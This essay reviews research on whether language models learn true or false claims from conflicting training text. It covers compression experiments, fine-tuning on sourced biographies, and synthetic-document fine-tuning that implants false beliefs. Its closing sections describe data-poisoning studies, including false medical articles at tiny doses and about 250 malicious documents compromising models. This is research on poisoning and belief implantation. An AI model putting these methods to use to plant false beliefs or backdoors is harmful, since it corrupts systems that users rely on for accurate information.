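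The most direct test of the hypothesis uses several false rules for each type of problem. If the program chooses among them at random, a model can learn every rule but still can't predict which one comes next. If a feature of the problem determines the choice, which Krestnikov calls a learnable selector, the model can learn that too, and the whole false system becomes compressible. In models with 474 million parameters, making the selector learnable lowered the correct solution's share from about 55% to 43%.

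The hypothesis predicts the direction of this change, and the false system may have gained because it had become easier to compress. But the two training texts were not matched in other respects, so another difference between them could have caused the drop. The size of the drop also fits the hypothesis poorly. A false system as compressible as the truth should bring the share down to 50%, but the share fell lower, and Krestnikov has not found out why. The paper therefore presents the shift as a measurement and compression as one interpretation of it.

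### How far a coherent falsehood can get

In these experiments, a false system is coherent if its answers are predictable, even if it doesn't make mathematical sense. In one early test, the wrong solutions made every sum 1 too large and every difference 2 too small, so subtraction no longer undid addition. The correct solutions still won only 49% of pairs. Each problem had only one wrong solution, so splitting cannot distort this figure.

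The models favor a coherent error when it is more common than the truth. The 3.5-million-parameter models preferred the false system in 53% of pairs when correct and wrong solutions were equally common, 72% when 60% of the solutions were wrong, 85% when 70% were wrong, and 90% when 80% were wrong. Because a single program applied a single rule, the extra wrong solutions are closer to copies than to independent reports, but the model cannot detect this.

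One of the coherent wrong rules lost to the correct rule, so predictability alone doesn't guarantee an even split. The compression hypothesis allows this exception because it predicts an even split only between rules of about equal length.

In the paper's first version, Krestnikov also tested whether evidence could overcome a consistent false rule. In some training texts, a false calculation predicted a total of 40 and the next line reported a count of 50. The mismatch did not restore a clear preference for correct mathematics. The false rule always fell short by the same amount, *a*, and a model could learn that regularity as one more rule. Adding a different excuse for each mismatch made no difference, and the models preferred the correct solution in 48.2% of pairs on ordinary problems. These longer texts were harder for the small models to learn, which weakens the negative result. Still,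 the failure is clearer than the even split described above, because this training text contained evidence against the false rule.

Including a check in the solution had a larger effect. For example, a solution that multiplied by the false rule would then undo each step and report the remainder. The remainder was always zero for correct solutions, but for false ones it varied with the problem. With the check, the smallest models favored the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 44.3% without it. This rate ranged from 96% for reversed arithmetic to 35% for problems about tangent lines, where the check was only approximate.

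Yet when Krestnikov gave these models ordinary problems with no check, they preferred the correct answer in only 43.3% of pairs. They had evidently learned that a false solution ends in an unpredictable number, but they had not learned from the failed checks to avoid the false rule.

### Claims the author withdrew

The first version, from March 2026, was titled *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* and relied mainly on pair accuracy. Its central evidence for compression was an experiment with one, two, three, five or ten false rules per type of problem, chosen at random. Pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. The preference for truth appeared to return gradually as coherence declined.

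Frequency matching predicts the same kind of rise. With two false rules, the correct solution has a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one has 0.25, so a model with no preference for truth would still do well on the pairwise comparison. Krestnikov withdrew the original interpretation and now reports this experiment and others on description length as negative controls rather than evidence for a mechanism.

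The first version also reported that the smallest models preferred correct solutions in 83% of pairs, and in 67% when only one solution in ten was correct. The current version gives somewhat lower figures and no longer presents either as evidence of a preference. If nine-tenths of the solutions are wrong but their errors are spread evenly over ten possibilities, the correct solution is still the most common single answer, with a frequency of 0.10 compared with 0.09 for each wrong one.

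That correction matters for the many other studies that compare a true statement with one sampled falsehood. When a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, part of the apparent preference for truth may arise because the wrong answers split probability among themselves, which makes each one less likely.

### From mathematics to ordinary text

Unlike most disputed subjects, mathematics has answers that are clearly right or wrong, a short set of rules that generates all the right ones, and errors that Krestnikov can list in full. The training text also has no named sources, so the experiments can't show whether a model would learn to trust one author more than another. In an invented world of 50 entities and 15 rules, described in ordinary sentences, correct statements won 57.7% of pairs against random errors (again uncorrected) and 46.6% against coherent ones.

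Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia, replacing the names of people, places and other entities in half of the paragraphs. When the replacements were consistent, models of all four sizes preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs, much as in mathematics. The random replacements gave no usable result because a test paragraph had 2,764 possible false versions on average. Even a model trained only on the original paragraphs gave the true version a share of 1.7% to 5.6%, when it should have been near 100%. For example, if the true name has a probability of 0.02 and each of 2,764 false names has 0.0003, the true name is 67 times as likely as each false one, but its share is only 2.4%. The share measure therefore works only when the list of possible errors is fairly short, which rules out most questions about ordinary facts.

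### Other experiments with controlled text

Three other recent studies vary errors or repetition in artificial training text. All three use randomly chosen false answers, so they can support or challenge the result about random errors, but the finding about coherent errors still has no independent check.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who write about fictional people and places. Most of their experiments further trained a GPT-2 model that had already learned English, rather than training one from scratch. In one experiment, each expert knew a fixed fraction of the facts and made separate random errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy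 stayed close to that of a single expert.

Frequency matching predicts this pattern. The truth gets about a fifth of the probability and the rest is split among errors that are each less likely, so choosing the most likely answer finds the truth. This splitting makes preference harder for researchers to measure, but it helps users. *Transcendence* (2024) had already found the same advantage in low-temperature sampling, which concentrates on the most likely tokens. According to Abreu and colleagues, a model trained on the games of chess players rated 1000 could play at a rating of 1500. The benefit disappears if the players make the same mistakes.

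Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model can still outperform its sources in that case if people write mostly about what they know. Imagine one expert who is always right about a subject and nine people who are right 10% of the time and otherwise repeat the same mistake. If all ten write equally often, the mistake outnumbers the truth by 8.1 to 1.9. If each writes in proportion to their accuracy, the truth is more common, by 1.09 to 0.81. In the experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects. The model does not need to recognize experts, because the correct answer becomes more frequent when non-experts write less. The experiments draw each expert's errors separately, so they do not include a misconception that everyone shares.

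Repetition and noise have a different effect when the contradiction is within a single document. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the standard type of language model network) on biographies of 50,000 invented people. When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but could not take new facts from the context. When each document contained two paraphrased biographies of each person, the models learned to do both, and they followed the context whenever it contradicted their memory, even if the memory was strong.

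The researchers next changed 1% of the details in the first biography of each pair and left the second one correct. As the models' memory improved, they switched from following the context to following memory. Kim and colleagues explain that copying from the first biography could be right at most 99% of the time, while recall could be more accurate. This resembles how a Bayesian reader would learn the reliability of each source and rely on the better one.

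But the models also stopped using the context for people who weren't in the training text, even though they had no memory of them to rely on, and answered only 31.5% of those questions correctly. When a few people appeared very often in the training text and most appeared rarely, accuracy on new people rose to 84.0%. The models then relied on memory for the people who appeared often and on the context for those who appeared rarely. The benefit was smaller when more of the training text was wrong, and accuracy on new people was 57.4% when 10% of the details were wrong.

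Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in saved training stages of Pythia, a family of open models. Those models first followed the context and later came to favour memory, most strongly in the largest versions. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody varied the errors in Pythia's training text. The study agrees with Krestnikov's result in one respect, since a small proportion of random errors did not stop its models from learning the correct facts. It also found that models learn from such errors how far to rely on the text in their context.

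A document's earlier mistakes can also be evidence about its later statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on pairs of facts that were either both true or both random. A model that can tell whether the first fact is false can predict the second one better. When there are many possible false answers, knowing the kind of pair lowers the average loss on the second fact by one bit if half of the pairs are true, but by only 0.08 bits if 99% are true.

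Even that small benefit was enough to change how the models predicted the second fact. With 99% true pairs, the models memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches, and at that stage they predicted a true second fact whether the first was true or false. After about 7,500 batches, they began to give it less probability when the first was false. The change came later when false pairs were rarer, and it did not occur in fully trainable models trained without false pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues saw a related effect in Llama 3 8B, a Meta model trained on ordinary text, where two false sentences before a question made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable than two true sentences did.

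Of the models in these experiments, this one comes closest to judging a source by its record, since it uses a statement it can check to predict one that follows. But it learns to expect more falsehoods from an unreliable document, which helps prediction and can make its answers less accurate. The experiment also defines the true answer as the one that appears most often with each subject, so it can't test what a model would do with a document that is right when most of the others are wrong.

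## Experiments that fine-tune models on conflicting sources

Unlike Krestnikov's training texts, those in two papers from 2024 include sources that a model could come to trust or distrust. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on invented statements about people, which let them control what each source claimed and how often it was right.

### Newspapers against novels

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style, such as a newspaper's, presented the first set, and five in another style, such as a novel's, presented the second. In one example, the newspaper version gives Olivia Hamilton's birthplace as Nanjing, while the novel version, which opens with "Once upon a time", gives it as Paris.

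The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, for five epochs (passes through the data). They then stated both versions of each claim in short, plain sentences and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the first style's version. Every claim has exactly one rival and all claims appear equally often, so frequency matching predicts a score of 50%. Having a single rival also prevents probability from being split among many errors, a problem that distorted the pairwise comparisons in mathematics.

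| First style against second | All five details | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
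| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The model favoured the two formal styles over the two informal ones and showed no preference within either pair. It also learned faster from formal text when it trained on a single style with no contradictions.

These preferences are weak. Only the style separates the two versions, so a reader who trusted newspapers even slightly more than novels would choose the newspaper's version every time. The model chose it in 64% of cases. The preference is also uneven, and much of it comes from birth dates. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the average for newspapers against novels hardly changed, at 64.8%, but the scores for some details changed a lot. The score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

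In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models trained on translated biographies also preferred newspapers, though less strongly (57.2% and 60.1%). All four models of about 7 billion parameters favoured good spelling, with scores between 53.3% and 59.5%.

### Where the preference comes from

A newspaper is more likely than a novel to agree with the rest of a model's training text. Li and colleagues proposed that models learn which features of a text predict this agreement, and then favour claims in texts with those features.

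They tested this with invented newspapers, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from group A or group B. For example, a group A newspaper might give a person's birthplace as Toronto, while a group B newspaper gave it as Tokyo. For some people, the researchers added biographies without a named source, such as nine that repeated Toronto and one that repeated Tokyo. They added none for the remaining people, and tested the model only on that second set. Any preference for group A therefore had to come from how often its newspapers agreed with the unsourced biographies of other people.

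When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the scores stayed close to 50%. They rose as the support became more lopsided. The same thing happened when the source was always "Global News" and the groups differed only in volume number, below 1,000 for one and above 1,000 for the other. The model had learned a numerical rule for which issues to favor. With nine-to-one support, the preference kept growing until about the tenth epoch, so the model needed many examples to learn it.

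The researchers then applied the method to the model's preference for newspapers over novels, which came from pretraining. Equal support for both sources removed the preference, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it.

This reversal is good evidence that agreement with other text can produce a preference. The preference disappeared when the support was equal, even though the novels were just as wordy. This counts against the rival explanation that novels are simply harder to learn from because of their extra words, although that explanation fits the slower learning on informal text. The evidence about pretraining is weaker. Li and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can create and erase a preference like the original one, but they never varied the agreement between styles in a pretraining corpus, so how the original preference arose remains open.

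Truth discovery methods also judge a source by its agreement with the majority, and they too can mistake copies for independent support. In this experiment, a program produced all nine supporting biographies by inserting one invented record into different templates. A careful reader who knew this would have counted them as a single report, but the model treated the newspaper as more reliable because it agreed with them. The experiment had no condition with independent support, so it can't show whether a model would treat independent reports differently from copies.

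### Learning which tag to believe

The other 2024 paper, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), removed every clue to reliability that a model could have learned in pretraining. It replaced source names with tags, which are random six-character strings such as "qwerty", and replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name, so "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra.

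In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about those aliases. Definitions with one tag were always reliable. If one defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag were always wrong. For example, one might define abc as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

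The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. A definition with the reliable tag might identify bgn as Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag might identify qwe as Curie. The researchers then asked the model what bgn and qwe did for a living. A model that had internalized the definition of qwe would answer "scientist". The researchers scored an answer as correct if it fitted the definition, whichever tag the definition carried, so a low score means the model made little use of the definitions.

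The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. The researchers ran it 20 times with different tags, aliases and divisions of the data. The model internalized new definitions more when they had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically clear on questions like those in training, and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

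The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this behaviour. The training loss was also nearly the same for both kinds of definition, which means the model learned to predict them about equally well, but it still used one kind more than the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. The first stage changed how the model learned from later text, although the training procedure was not designed to do that.

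Of the experiments described so far, this one is the closest to the local reductionist's method of trusting a speaker because of their record. But in the first stage, the model still absorbed some of the wrong definitions marked with the unreliable tag, despite the answers that contradicted them. Its accuracy on new questions was slightly lower for aliases with wrong definitions than for aliases with no definition.

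### What strengthens the effect

The gap between the tags grew as they became better predictors of accuracy. When definitions with each tag were correct half the time, the model ignored the tags and internalized a definition only if the answers supported it. When definitions were correct 95% of the time with the reliable tag and 5% of the time with the unreliable one, the model relied more on the tags than on the answers. It internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

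The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and increased with model size. This may partly reflect general knowledge, because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom to notice that a definition is false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect in three other language models and an image classifier. A weak version appeared in a small transformer trained from scratch on definitions that linked aliases to numbers, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text.

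The effect depended heavily on word order. The researchers tried all six orders of tag, alias and name, and on direct questions about names they found the effect only when the name came last. Part of the cause is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". This explains why the effect was missing when the name preceded the alias. With the order alias, name, tag, the effect also disappeared on questions about names and was weak on the others. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that their model internally grouped newspapers by reliability when their names opened the biographies, but not when the names came at the end. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so it processes a claim before a source named afterwards.

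One result fits badly with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. A Bayesian reader would trust an unknown source less than one that is always right and more than one that is always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they mixed the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected. One possible explanation is that the first stage tied both familiar tags to questions about what people did and where they lived, which made their definitions less useful for questions about names. The evidence that the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones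 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it favors reliable sources over unknown ones.

### Two possible mechanisms

The first proposed mechanism is similarity between the gradients of definitions and those of related questions. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients of a definition and a related question point in similar directions, training on the definition also improves the answer to the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity during the first stage, using definitions and questions the model had not yet trained on, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag.

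Earlier theoretical work suggests why such an alignment might arise. Training on small batches of examples tends to lead models to weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency is weaker with larger batches. As the hypothesis predicts, the effect of the tags shrank as the batches grew and practically vanished at 16,000 examples per batch, close to the whole dataset. But the models trained with large batches also did worse on everything else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

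The second hypothesis is that the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to retrieve only those with the reliable tag, because only those helped it answer questions in the first stage. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell which tag had introduced the alias in a question. With the standard word order, the probe couldn't identify the tag or even tell whether the alias had a definition. The model is therefore unlikely to check a claim's source when it answers. It may instead have learned to retrieve only from where it stores definitions with the reliable tag, which would exclude the unreliable ones without any check. The two hypotheses are compatible, since the first is about how training produces the behaviour and the second is about how the network carries it out.

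A third reading is that the tags came to mean something like "it is true that" and "it is false that". The researchers find this helpful as a description but point out that neither stage's loss required the model to apply those meanings to new aliases. They also tested the meanings directly by skipping the first stage and using "is" and "is not" as tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not". But "is" gave no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as the country where they lived, so a plain denial had failed to keep the denied identity out of the model's related answers.

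### Implanting a claim against earlier knowledge

Both 2024 papers used people or aliases that were new to the model. Later experiments have tried to replace something the model had already learned. *Believe It or Not* assesses a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that all present a false claim as established fact, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. For each claim, the main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

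The 24 claims varied in plausibility. One was that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022, another that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and another that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most of the claims affected the models' work on tasks that never mentioned them. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F might use that temperature when writing software for a smart oven. These models usually kept asserting the claim when told that they had trained on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model.

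The model used the least plausible claims in response to some prompts but not others. When trained on the inverse cube law, it applied the law to physics problems but marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Fine-tuning had added the new claim without removing the old one, and which one the model used depended on how the request was worded.

The probability that the original model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted fairly well how successfully fine-tuning instilled a claim, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the implausible claims. A Bayesian reader would also need more evidence for a claim that starts out improbable. But all 40,000 documents elaborated on a single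 invented description, and a reader who knew that would have given them little more weight than the description alone.

The researchers also varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on questions that required the model to reason from the claim. In ordinary text, variety is a reasonable sign that sources are independent, because people who write separately choose different angles, but a program can easily imitate it.

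The apparent credibility of the people and institutions cited in the documents had no clear effect on how much the models believed the claims. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known names, plausible invented ones, or none. Replacing technical vocabulary with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. However, the largest drop came on a test in which the model chooses between two highly technical descriptions, and the rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

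Two differences in design may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2024 papers. Here every fine-tuning document supported the same claim, so famous and obscure institutions never contradicted each other. The documents also gave no evidence that some institutions were more accurate than others. Li and colleagues' invented newspapers likewise had no effect when the other biographies supported both groups equally. Famous names might still have carried some authority over from pretraining, but the experiment found none, which suggests that any such authority is small compared with the effect of thousands of consistent documents.

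All these results depend on what counts as belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports replicating some earlier results with synthetic documents. It argues that measurement is the main problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could check. The inverse cube case supports this view, since the model would count as believing the claim on one test and rejecting it on another.

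### Documents that announce their own falsehood

*Believe It or Not* put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was false, which is about the plainest evidence of unreliability a reader could get. A short version stated that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the claim and identified the untrue parts. A third version announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

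The notices lowered belief only in the most implausible claims. They had little or no effect on the others, even though the same models readily recognized the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. The original Llama model also rated most of the documents as obviously synthetic before it trained on them, but still adopted the claims. The model's ability to judge documents in its context had little influence on how training changed its weights.

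The training objective helps to explain the gap, because the model is trained to predict a false sentence after the notice just as it would be a true one. It could have lowered its loss by learning that the claim appears only after a notice, but it seems to have learned the claim in a way that led it to repeat the claim without a notice too. The main experiments relied on a related effect. They began every synthetic document with a fixed tag, which made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations but had little effect on whether it believed the claim.

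One kind of label did work. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations that opened with an instruction listing the false claims and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the claims. The same approach was only partly successful in documents, where it removed the model's belief in the most implausible claims and, on one test, weakened its belief in the others.

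The researchers suggest that the instruction made training change how the model answered when playing a role, but not how it ordinarily answered. A simpler possibility is that the model could predict its replies by copying the false description from the opening instruction, so training stored less of it in the weights. Copying can't be the full explanation, because the longer notice also summarized the claim and did not prevent belief.

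The notices may also have failed because nothing in the synthetic documents or the web pages mixed with them showed that text after a notice tends to be wrong. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the random tags had no meaning of their own, but the training data included thousands of answers that contradicted the unreliable tag's definitions. So far, such evidence in the training data has affected what a model internalizes more dependably than a notice with a clear meaning in English, although the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

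### Whether later training overrides earlier training

The synthetic documents also had the advantage of coming last in training. In the 2024 experiments, the conflicting claims appeared in the same stage of training, so order can't explain which one the model adopted. When a false claim is introduced after pretraining, the model may adopt it partly because it came later.

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) varied only the order of the training data. They generated yearly records from 2000 to 2024 for 25,000 invented people, whose employers and some other details changed over time. Each record began with its year. They trained small models from scratch on the same records, either in date order or shuffled.

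The models trained in date order did well on the period they had just been trained on and poorly on earlier ones, and this cycle repeated with every pass through the data. The models trained on shuffled data were as accurate about where a person worked in 2005 as in 2020. Both groups were trained on the same sentences equally often, so frequency can't explain the difference.

Zhao and Zhu explain it by how much the year helps the model predict. Among records that are close together in training, the benefit of knowing the year is

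lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = I(value; year | person and attribute)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the value given the person and the attribute. When the records are in date order, it is close to zero because few people change jobs between one record and the next. The model can ignore the year and replace the old employer when a new one appears. In shuffled text, two records with different employers may be close together, and only the year distinguishes them. A date on a claim therefore helps a model keep both versions if the training data makes the date useful.

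Later training could also overturn a claim quickly. Zhao and Zhu took the finished models and trained each one on a sentence with a new value, such as a different employer, until the new value became more probable than the old one. In the versions without dates, the largest models needed a median of 49 steps if they had trained in date order and 118 if they had trained on shuffled records. They approximate the number of steps as

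*N* = *D* / (η*A*‖*g*‖₁)

where *D* is ln[P(old)/P(new)] before the update, η is the learning rate, *g* is the initial gradient and *A* is a constant fitted to the data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed numbers. The models trained in date order were easier to change mainly because their initial gradients were larger. They did not usually start with much less confidence in the old value.

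Favouring the latest claim is sensible for facts that change, such as a person's current employer. It can correct the bias towards outdated answers that comes from training on many old documents. When Zhao and Zhu briefly fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model, on recent records in date order, its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. But for a fixed fact, such as the date a museum opened, the same tendency would favour whichever document the model was trained on last, whether that was the town register or a forum post.

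Models do not always adopt a claim that they encounter later in training. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on altered facts such as "the capital of Germany is Paris". When tested on facts it had not known before this training, the model gave the false answer in 55.6% of cases, neither the true nor the false answer in 37.2%, and the true answer in the remaining 7.1%. A model's failure to repeat a new falsehood is therefore weak evidence that an older belief prevented the model from learning it.

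A model can also forget earlier facts when nothing contradicts them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on a model that learned twenty different facts one after another. When the training text for each fact was a single repeated statement, accuracy on questions about the first nineteen fell to 1% by the end. Training on varied examples of each fact helped substantially, but accuracy stayed below 50%. Some of the advantage of later claims may therefore come from ordinary forgetting, which would happen whatever the later text was about.

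A model might resolve conflicts better if it could tell when it had learned each claim. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases in sequence. A linear probe could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases the probe had not trained on. In a two-stage version, they trained the model to report which stage an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time. Some of the information about training order remained after 30 more epochs on all the data mixed together.

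Information about training stage is less useful for settling contradictions than these figures suggest. Two conflicting claims about a museum concern the same museum, so the model would need to know when it read each claim. When the researchers included every alias in both stages but split the questions about each alias between the stages, the probe identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mixed training eliminated even this small advantage. The researchers did not test contradictory statements from different stages, and they found no evidence that models use this information when they answer ordinary questions.

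## Evidence from real training corpora and deployed assistants

Researchers cannot control what every document in a real training corpus claims, but they can count what a corpus contains if its text is public, as it is for a few open models, including OLMo and Pythia. They can then compare these counts with the models' answers. The companies behind most popular assistants keep their training text secret. Many of these assistants also search the web, so a false answer may come from the model's weights or from a page the assistant has just retrieved.

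### How often a fact appears

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with ten such documents to more than 55% on those with ten thousand. They also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

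*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo's probability of recalling a fact correctly increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. This relationship appeared early in training and strengthened over time. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model increased both with mentions of an entity under any name and with mentions under the name used in the question.

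How often a fact's subject and answer appear together predicts a model's accuracy better than the subject's popularity does. *LMEnt* (2025) compared several predictors and found that the number of passages containing both correlated most strongly with accuracy. Between checkpoints, its one-billion-parameter model both learned and forgot a larger share of frequent facts than of rare ones. The higher rate of forgetting may be partly because a model can only forget what it has learned.

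These results show that models know more about subjects they have read about often, but not that they favour the more common of two conflicting claims. A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never learned that fact, even if no document contradicts it. Counting shared mentions also ignores what a document says about the pair, so a page denying that the museum opened in 1912 would count in favour of 1912. A direct test of conflict would count the documents that assert each answer and compare their ratio with the probabilities the model gives those answers.

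Frequency can also influence answers that no document states. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's training text and found that larger ones tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model could often guess which of two countries is larger by choosing the one mentioned more often in its training text, though this shortcut would fail for a small country that is often in the news.

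### Common misconceptions

A popular myth is a coherent error, because thousands of people repeat the same wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested models on 817 questions, most written to elicit such myths. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Frequency matching offers a simple explanation, since a larger model predicts human text better, including its mistakes.

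Lin and colleagues tested many of the questions on GPT-3 and removed most of those it answered correctly, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often models of that period repeated myths in general. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or outdated. Models can also exploit the benchmark's wording, for example if denials are true more often than confident assertions. To remove such clues, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) rewrites myths so that they contain negations but are still false.

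OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that it improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant's correct answers about well-known myths are therefore weak evidence that pretraining favours truth over popularity. Human raters may have taught it those answers, or taught it to be suspicious of that kind of question.

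*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models at different stages of pretraining examples of true claims that sound true and false claims that sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judges claims by how true they sound should do badly on this test. Models switched back and forth during pretraining between judging by truth and judging by how true a claim sounded, and their performance did not improve steadily. This suggests that a model can distinguish what is true from what sounds true at some stages, but may lose the tendency to do so with further training.

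*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to identify a false statement as false when its estimated frequency was higher. The frequencies were elicited estimates rather than corpus counts, so the finding only suggests a link between repetition in training text and belief.

### Facts that changed

The greater number of older documents in training data seems to make models favour outdated answers. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Bowen Zhao and colleagues asked Llama 2 thousands of questions whose answers change over time. Its pretraining data ran to 2022, but it mostly gave older answers, often from around 2019. Prompting or fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2022 improved its performance on that year by up to 62% in relative terms, even when the question didn't mention a date. This suggests that the model had often learned the newer answer but did not give it by default.

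Some of the excess old text is duplicated. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia pages. The version a model predicted best often dated from well before the training cutoff its developer reported. Cheng and colleagues traced this to new web crawls that contain many old pages and to filters that fail to remove near-duplicates. Pretraining on these copies reinforces the old answer, even though the copies add no evidence for it.

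### Small amounts of false medical text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced small parts of The Pile, a public training collection, with medical articles containing false claims, then trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. In the first experiments, the false text made up 0.5% or 1% of all tokens and targeted ten medical topics. Later experiments targeted only vaccines and used a much smaller share of false text. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each output then judged whether it was harmful.

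The models produced 4.8% more harmful content (*p* = 0.03) at the lowest dose of false text, which was 0.001% of 100 billion training tokens, or about 2,000 articles. At the higher doses, they also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the false articles had not targeted. The models trained on false text did as well as unaltered models on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

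The result at the lowest dose is small and only just statistically significant. The models were small and had no post-training of the kind that changed GPT-4's answers to common myths. The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, most of which isn't about vaccines, so the false articles made up a much larger share of the text about vaccines. The study therefore doesn't show that one false article can outweigh 100,000 accurate ones on the same subject.

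### Number against proportion

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the attack's success depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their proportion. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), cites the result for the 13-billion-parameter model.

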